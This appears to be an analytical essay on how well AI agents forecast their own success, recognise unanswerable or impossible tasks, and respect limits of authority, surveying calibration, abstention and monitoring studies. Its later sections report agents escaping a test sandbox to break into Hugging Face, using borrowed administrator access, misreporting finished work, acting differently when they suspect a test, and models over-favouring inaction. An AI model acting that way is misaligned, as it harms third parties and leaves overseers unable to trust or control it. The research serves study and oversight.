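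TasteVal, a benchmark from October 2026, tests the choice of experiments and the prediction of their results. These skills can also conflict. For an experiment with two possible results, one of which has probability $p$, the expected information from running it is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when both results are equally likely and 0.29 when one has a 95% chance. If all else is equal, a lab learns more from experiments whose results it can't predict. A model that forecasts results accurately could still choose badly if it favoured experiments it was sure about.

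### Expert agreement and truth

The experts behind a benchmark built on expert agreement may be wrong. If two experts' errors were independent and each was right 87% of the time, they would agree on about 77% of pairs, the figure estimated for *TASTE*. But experts often share errors. Wen, Si and colleagues found that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled people. If most researchers have this bias, they will agree on the wrong idea, and a model that chooses correctly will lose marks.

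Using measured results instead of opinions would remove this problem where results exist. Baig and colleagues reply that much safety research has no such results because it concerns the risks of AI systems that nobody has built yet, and that waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of the research. They also argue that a model that predicts experts' preferences well could substitute for their feedback and speed up their work. That is a reasonable argument for using the benchmark to measure usefulness, but the experts' preferences could still be wrong.

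The recorded discussions suggest that the two standards, experimental results and informed opinion, can be used together for different questions. Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of a proposal's importance, novelty and tractability. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal. Experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, and developers could train models on the results. Judging how much a problem matters would still require informed opinion, even if every experiment worked.

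## Predicting one's own success on long tasks

An agent that carries out a plan itself has to judge its own reliability as well as the plan, often over dozens of steps in which one unnoticed mistake can spoil the rest. A lab forecasting a research result can usually assume that competent people will carry out the method, and judge only the method.

### One answer and forty commands

A model only has to assess what it already knows to judge whether it can name a capital city, but to judge whether it can finish a database migration, it has to assess commands it hasn't written yet, error messages it hasn't seen, and its own chance of noticing when something goes wrong.

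Small misjudgements about single steps can produce a large error in the forecast for a long task. Suppose a migration takes 40 commands and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each command right 97% of the time will complete about 30% of its migrations. If it believes its rate is 99%, it will forecast 67%, so an error of two points per command becomes an error of 37 points for the task. The forecast should also account for how well the agent checks its work. If the agent notices and repairs half its mistakes, it will complete 55% of its migrations instead of 30%.

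### Forecasts from three coding models

Kaddour and colleagues collected such forecasts, called P(IS), from three models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Before the work began, the forecasting agent saw the task and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the attempt so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch.

| Model | Tasks completed | Forecast before | Forecast at 75% of steps | Forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
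|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For every model, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by at least 34 percentage points, whether the forecast was made before or after the work. Across all methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of forecasts for completed tasks gave a chance below 30%.

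All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes a task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser built on Chromium. Beforehand, the agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the work required the exact name of an option inside Chromium. After reading the patch, it gave 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Once a patch contains an option name, it may be harder to notice that nobody has confirmed the name is right.

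The models' overconfidence doesn't come from favouring their own work. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT had completed more of the 100 tasks.

The evidence that forecasts get worse after the work is weak. The 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. AUROC is lower after the work in all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The overconfidence, however, is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

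During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. The drop was of little use as a warning of failure, because average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell further on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 at the first checkpoint to 0.52 at the last, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Falling confidence may have been a poor warning because successful attempts also include error messages and abandoned approaches, so an agent that lowers its confidence after every setback will do so in both successful and failed attempts.

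Three quarters of the way through, Claude gave itself an average 17% chance of success, which was lower than its actual success rate. Once the patches were finished, its average estimate was 61%. This jump fits the idea that a complete patch raises confidence whether or not it works.

### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving a probability of success. This lowered every model's confidence, but it would help identify failed patches only if confidence fell more for them than for successful ones.

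| Model | Drop on patches that passed | Drop on patches that failed | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.37 → 0.24 |

The instruction lowered all of GPT's forecasts by roughly the same amount. Platt scaling of the ordinary forecasts reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) much more than the instruction did, probably by bringing them all close to the overall success rate of 35%.

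The instruction may have helped Gemini and Claude find real faults. For example, one patch for a library catalogue added a missing field to a search. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the result, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. But the extra drop in estimates for failed patches was not statistically significant for either model ($p = 0.18$ for Gemini and $0.09$ for Claude), and the longer review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

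Under ordinary instructions, a second opinion from another model helped little. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Learning from failure during a task

An agent might predict its own success better after seeing itself fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Its earlier attempts and their results stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them.

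Accepting every contract therefore earned nothing on average. A model that was only modestly able to tell which contracts would succeed could profit only by declining some. If 65% of the contracts in the half it rated highest would succeed, accepting only that half would earn 15 cents per offer. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept about half the contracts, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero.

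Every model still predicted success more than half the time after nine contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so their poor choices came mainly from poor forecasts. Earlier results changed only each model's context, not its parameters, so these findings aren't evidence about feedback training.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude model configurations 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs, and asked for a forecast after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step in only four of the ten configurations. The Sonnet models' confidence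 rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

Confidence rose during the work in these Sonnet models but fell in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also took forecasts from different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in another agent's attempt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, which also found that agents were consistently overconfident, suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. Developers could test this explanation by asking both the agent doing the work and a separate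 agent to judge the same unfinished attempt.

### Optimism in longer projects

A research project can take an agent many hours, which gives it more chances to correct a bad forecast. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code and data from five award-winning machine-learning papers, removed each paper's own method, and asked them to beat the earlier methods. An agent running GPT-5 did so in one of 15 runs. That run also beat the paper's own method, so always predicting failure would have missed the best result.

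In the transcripts, agents made several forecasts that their own results contradicted. In one project on reinforcement learning, the agent wrote that its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the existing method's was 3,395. Earlier, after changing the code, it had predicted substantial improvement without first running a basic check. In another project, an agent using Claude Code saw that a training log had stopped updating at 12:57. It kept checking the log into the evening and attributed the lack of updates to delayed output, but the training had crashed.

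Garikaparthi and colleagues describe agents that commit to a method early and blame poor results on settings or short training times. They drew these examples from more than 35 runs but didn't collect numerical forecasts, so the transcripts show how overconfidence can waste a day's work, but not how often it does.

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business software almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. It got an error message when a command was badly formed, but not when a business decision was bad. The paper suggests that training on code, where passing tests and running scripts give clear feedback, teaches models to treat code that runs as a completed task. It reports no training experiment to test this.

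Newer models can still be overconfident, at least on shorter tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six developers to research and answer questions. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. Across all the models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more.

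### What rewards for success change

The studies so far tested finished models without their earlier versions, so they can't show that feedback caused the overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) comes closer to a before-and-after comparison by testing Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a model trained from it. *Tmax* (2026) describes that training as reinforcement learning with a reward based only on outcomes. Both models and the larger GLM-5.2 forecast their own success on 100 command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, then attempted each task 32 times.

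| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Average forecast | about 80% | about 77% | about 86% |
| Brier score of forecasts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Success rate of attempts picked from Qwen's 32 | 54% | 55% | 65% |

Outcome training reduced the gap between forecast and success from 38 points to 22, but 13 of those 16 points came from a higher success rate and only about three from lower forecasts. All three models had worse Brier scores than they would have had by always forecasting their own overall success rate.

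The last row is a more direct test of judgement, because every model chose from the same attempts. A random choice would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Training made the model much better at completing tasks but hardly better at recognising completed ones. These results come from only one pair of models, and Qwen3.5-9B may have acquired its overconfidence earlier in training.

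*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tests the same question more cleanly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. A control run rewarded it for completing tasks and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for the accuracy of that confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.42 before this training and 0.43 after it. The model was therefore already overconfident, and rewarding success didn't correct this. However, the training didn't raise the success rate either, so stronger training might have a different effect.

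### Rewards for accurate forecasts

Hathidara then added a reward for accurate confidence. The agent attempted each task six times. At each step, the reward for confidence $c$ was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ was 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This extends the Brier reward from single answers to whole attempts by scoring every forecast, including the first, against the final outcome.

Each version also included a small bonus to keep the agent from always stating extreme numbers. One bonus rewarded confidence near 50%, and another rewarded confidence that differed from the average for the task. "Early" in the table means the first three steps.

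| Training | Tasks completed | ECE, all steps | Early AUROC | Success among the most confident 10% of early steps | Early AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 49% | 0.61 |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 0.43 | 0.71 | 47% | 0.57 |
| Brier reward, bonus near 50% | 19.4% | 0.12 | 0.76 | 56% | 0.59 |
| Brier reward, bonus for spread | 18.9% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 64% | 0.66 |

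Much of the fall in ECE came from learning that most steps belong to failed attempts. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps led to success. Always stating 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the four versions trained for accuracy scored between 0.044 and 0.054. The bonus for stating confidence near 50% stopped the agent from stating very low numbers. With that bonus, stating 14% earns the most reward on an attempt certain to fail, which helps explain the higher ECE in the third row.

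The better early AUROC shows that the agent learned more than its average success rate. As the last column shows, Hathidara tested two abilities separately and found that training made the agent better at telling easy tasks from hard ones, with no reliable gain over the starting model in telling which of six attempts at the same task were going well. The first ability alone can produce a good overall AUROC. It lets an agent pass hard migrations to an engineer, but the agent needs the second to know when to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong.

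This pattern follows partly from the reward. When all six attempts at a task fail, training favours lower confidence at every step, including the first, and the group provides no evidence of what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. In one check before training, with the model always choosing its most likely reply, its stated confidence was exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training made this number vary with the task.

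In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the same method did improve discrimination within a task. Early AUROC rose by 0.07 (interval 0.01 to 0.13), but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole episode. On a simulated shopping site, the agent succeeded too rarely for a clear result. Hathidara used only one training run for each ALFWorld reward, and even the trained agents were overconfident at their highest confidence levels. Across all steps, the step count predicted failure at least as well as the agents' confidence did, but it gives no information at the start of a task, when a warning would save the most work.

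Rewards for forecasts can also fail in ways that rewards for single answers rarely do. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that when the rewards for successful and failed attempts overlap, agents using tools can end up stating confidence that does not help distinguish success from failure. For example, the Brier version of the calibration reward for single answers gives 0 to any attempt stated with 0% confidence, whether it succeeds or fails. An agent that nearly always fails loses little reward by stating 0% every time. The paper proposes keeping every reward for a success above every reward for a failure, and reports that this improves calibration and the detection of failures.

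*Prospective Hindsight* (2026) has the agent predict its result before receiving feedback, then gives more weight in training to attempts where the prediction was far from the outcome. A failed migration would therefore change the agent more if it had predicted success than if it had predicted failure. The paper reports gains in performance and calibration on single-answer tasks and on a personal-assistant task with several turns.

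### Rewarding an honest report

An agent's forecast of its own success is of little use if it leaves out shortcuts the agent knows it took. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to admit such lapses. After answering, the model is asked to write a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

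Separating the rewards matters because a single reward can encourage an agent to hide what it left out. Suppose an agent skips a backup test and the evaluator doesn't notice. If one reward covers everything, admitting the omission lowers it. A separate reward for the admission adds to whatever the agent earned for its answer.

In one example, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" without making the lengths match, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. On tests designed to provoke such misconduct, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This seems to be a share of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. If it broke instructions in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations.

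OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's answers scored higher with this judge but became less accurate according to a stronger one. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI argues that a true account with evidence is easier to produce than a false one that the judge would score highly. The company calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

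Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. An agent that wrongly believes a migration worked will sincerely report success. Confessions also come after the work, too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database. Developers who want a warning beforehand still have to train the model to forecast its success and check those forecasts against the results.

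## Recognising missing information, moral stakes and limits of authority

An agent can accurately predict whether it will succeed at a task and still be wrong to start it. The request may leave out a fact that the answer depends on, the action may harm someone, or the quickest method may involve a system the agent has no permission to use. Here, "situation" means the facts that determine which response is appropriate.

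### A problem with one fact missing

A teacher writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1, and erases one of them. The remaining numbers average $35\tfrac{7}{17}$. Which number did she erase? The original list must have run from 1 to 69. Those numbers add up to 2,415, and the 68 that remain add up to $68 \times 35\tfrac{7}{17} = 2{,}408$, so she erased 7.

Without the words "beginning with 1", the numbers from 27 to 44 also fit. They add up to 639, and erasing 37 leaves 17 numbers that add up to 602. The problem then has more than one answer, so a model with good judgement should point out what is missing.

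Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compare two trained models' answers to this version. The model trained with an ordinary correctness reward assumed there were 18 numbers, which nothing in the problem implies, and answered 37. The other model, which had also practised on unanswerable problems, answered "I don't know" because the problem gave neither the first number nor the length of the list.

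To test this more widely, the researchers trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Ordinary training made all four models give that reply less often on three sets of unanswerable questions. On word problems with missing information, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. This compares the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that the training caused the change. Every training problem had an answer, so nothing offset the incentive to guess.

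In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares each model after ordinary training with the same model after the mixed training.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition problems |
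|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The smallest model needed more training on unanswerable problems. Its average rate on unanswerable questions stayed near 15% until these problems made up 30% of its training, when the rate rose to about 90%.

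The new reward also has a cost. Let $u$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, given everything the model can tell about it, and let $c$ be the chance that the model would solve the problem if it had an answer. Attempting it earns $(1-u)c$ on average and "I don't know" earns $u$, so giving up pays when

$$u > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

$u$ has to exceed 47% for a problem the model would solve nine times in ten, but only 9% for one it would solve one time in ten. The reward therefore encourages a model to treat hard problems as unanswerable. If half the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it does best by never attempting any. Accuracy on answerable problems did fall at that proportion, from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model.

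The results on factual questions don't show that the models recognise missing information outside mathematics. All the factual questions were unanswerable, and all the tests of accuracy were mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. Ruling this out would require a matching set of factual questions that have answers.

### Which stage of training reduces abstention

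*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader range of questions, drawn from 20 data sets covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters and missing details. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model abstains if it says it doesn't know, asks for the weight or explains why the question has no definite answer. The main score is recall, which measures how often the model abstains on questions where it should.

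The team tested Tülu 3 at each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised recall above that of the base model, but recall on questions with missing details dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the fine-tuning data contained few such prompts. Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward then lowered recall overall. Some of the earlier gains may be inflated because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the test's sources, but this can't explain the later fall.

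Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of rewards than the one with Tülu. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

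The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working but then gave a definite answer. Letting one of them reason at greater length raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one set of word problems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represented internally whether a problem was solvable but did not abstain when it wasn't. Some judgement of whether a problem can be solved evidently survives training. A prompt describing when to abstain also led the models to use some of it, with little increase in needless abstention.

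### Tasks that no agent can finish

An agent meets the same problem when a task requires a tool it doesn't have. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 such tasks from solvable ones. They had three strong models complete each original task, identified the tools that every successful attempt had used, and removed those tools. For instance, if every successful attempt at booking a flight used the payment tool, the new version has no payment tool. People checked 283 of the tasks and found that over 94% were impossible.

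Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 54.6% and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict this judgement, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of them than GPT-5.5 (60% against 51%). Results were worst in simulated customer service, where tasks run over several turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash went ahead with 99% of the impossible ones.

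Letting the models reason first consistently helped them stop, in contrast to the results on unanswerable questions. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since they told each agent to consider feasibility, while a mathematics problem normally implies that an answer exists. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor also reduced wrongful continuation, from 54.6% to 17.5%. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether rewards for completing tasks made them persist. A model that stopped at every task would score perfectly on wrongful continuation, so that score has to be read alongside how often a model abandons feasible tasks.

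Other tests examine what an agent reports after attempting a task. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disabled file-reading tools, or named a file that didn't exist, and checked whether the agent admitted that it couldn't do the work. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that this design is useful because, when a task has no valid solution, any claim of success reveals a shortcut.

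### Saying no to a moral dilemma

People may disagree about what to do in a moral dilemma even when they have every relevant fact. *CogBias* (2026) defines omission bias as the tendency to judge harmful omissions less harshly than equally harmful actions. This bias is easy to confuse with a habit of answering "no".

A nurse who discovers that a colleague has falsified safety checks could ask a model "Should I report him?" or "Should I keep quiet?" Answering "no" favours silence in the first case and reporting in the second. If a model answers "no" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 70% of the time, it recommends silence in 90% and 30% of cases. Across both wordings, it recommends silence 60% of the time on average but answers "no" 80% of the time. A researcher who used only the first wording would see a strong preference for inaction, even though much of the effect comes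 from the model's tendency to answer "no".

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' choices in 22 dilemmas with those of 285 people representative of the American population. Where a rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models usually favoured inaction, more strongly than people did. In a second study with 474 participants, most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both patterns appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

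The comparison with people doesn't establish which choices were right, because people have an omission bias too. Reversing advice when only the wording changes is a clearer fault, since no moral theory makes the duty to report a colleague depend on how the question is worded. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore aims to measure the omission bias that remains when the framing changes.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and concluded that the fine-tuning probably produced the biases. Chatbot training combines imitation, human preferences and practice in refusing harmful requests, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Refusal practice is a plausible cause. It rewards a model for declining to act, often in sentences that begin with "no", and the habit could spread to questions where inaction also does harm.

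Training on reasons might prevent this. If the only label for the nurse's first question is "yes", a model could learn to favour reporting, to favour the word "yes", or to respond to the danger to patients. An explanation that patients could die if the checks are false identifies the fact that matters. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes a similar method. A model reads safety rules and reasons about how they apply to a request, and another model selects the good examples. Developers then train on the reasoning and the answers without showing the rules again. OpenAI reported that its models became better at resisting attempts to bypass the rules and refused fewer harmless requests.

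Training on reasons does not always work better than training on verdicts, and it did not when GPT-4.1 was trained to predict research results. But those reasons were GPT-4.1's own explanations, and explanations based on agreed rules may work better. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same dilemmas and verdicts, but including reasons in the training data for only one copy. They could then reword the dilemmas, or change the fact the verdict depends on, and see which copy responds correctly.

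### An account nobody offered

An agent's permission to act depends on who has authorised what, and the finished work may not show whether it had permission. Suppose an agent has to copy a database by morning. With its own account, it finishes on time in 60% of attempts. It finds the password to an administrator's account in a configuration file, and using that account it would finish on time in 90%. A program compares the records in the morning and gives a reward of 1 if they match.

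The records match equally well whichever account the agent used, so the reward doesn't penalise acting without permission. Using the administrator's account earns 0.9 on average, and staying within the agent's authority earns 0.6. If the agent uses the administrator's account in 5% of attempts before training, the reweighting formula with $\beta = 10$ gives a rate of 51% after training.

Developers could subtract a penalty $k$ whenever a monitor catches the agent using the account. If the monitor catches a share $d$ of these cases, the penalty removes the advantage only when $dk > 0.3$. If it catches one case in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 3, over three times the reward for finishing the task.

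The agent has a stronger incentive to borrow the other account when it can't do the job at all with its own. Stopping to ask for access then earns 0, while borrowing earns 0.9. Developers can reward the agent for stopping, but a reward above 0.6 on every task would also make it abandon copies that it could usually finish. Grading therefore requires knowing which tasks are blocked, as it does with unanswerable mathematics problems.

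### What OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents were looking for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes their behaviour partly to training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside the bounds of their tasks, and that rewards reinforced this.

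One training task in OpenAI's technical report resembles the borrowed account. An agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent took administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward.

OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in the test. The rise during training is consistent with that, but the model was also becoming more capable, and one run can't separate the two explanations. A second run that didn't reward such probing would be better evidence. Outside reviewers could not settle the question either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The training runs in question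 had begun in May and June.

Blocked tasks were another factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* describes the agents' tasks as impossible under their configuration. OpenAI's count shows only that its models had not solved them, but an agent that could not earn reward by stopping would face much the same pressure either way.

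Some agents recognised the limits of their authority. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board and treated this as authorisation, although no person had given any. Others refused to take part. The failures therefore included misjudging who can grant permission and overriding a limit that the agent had noticed.

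In later tests, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt. Training alone therefore did not determine how the model behaved. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

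### Persistence and permission in later models

OpenAI then had trouble combining persistence with restraint. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation and on reporting its work. In some tests, the model continued without asking for permission or misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it had also become less likely to give up on difficult work.

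Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the decline. Rewards for persistence may have weakened the model's respect for permission, as in the database example. The two changes appeared in the same model, which justifies testing this explanation but not yet accepting it.

Evidence on the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, after improvements that included changes to grading during reinforcement learning. However, Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both could be correct, because a model may respect limits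 in ordinary work and still cross them in a simulated cyberattack.

The institute also noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can make models reason more often about whether they are being tested (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). This makes it harder to compare a model's conduct before and after training. Suppose a model oversteps its authority in 20% of the cases it believes are real and 5% of those it suspects are tests. If training raises the share of test cases it suspects from 10% to 50%, the measured rate of overstepping falls from 18.5% to 12.5%, although the model is as likely as before to overstep when it believes a case is real.

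Suspicion could also distort the result in the other direction, if a model attacks a target because it believes nothing real is at stake. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found GPT-6 Astra's behaviour concerning. The model's reasoning showed uncertainty about whether it was in a simulation, and it attacked even targets it had described as real.
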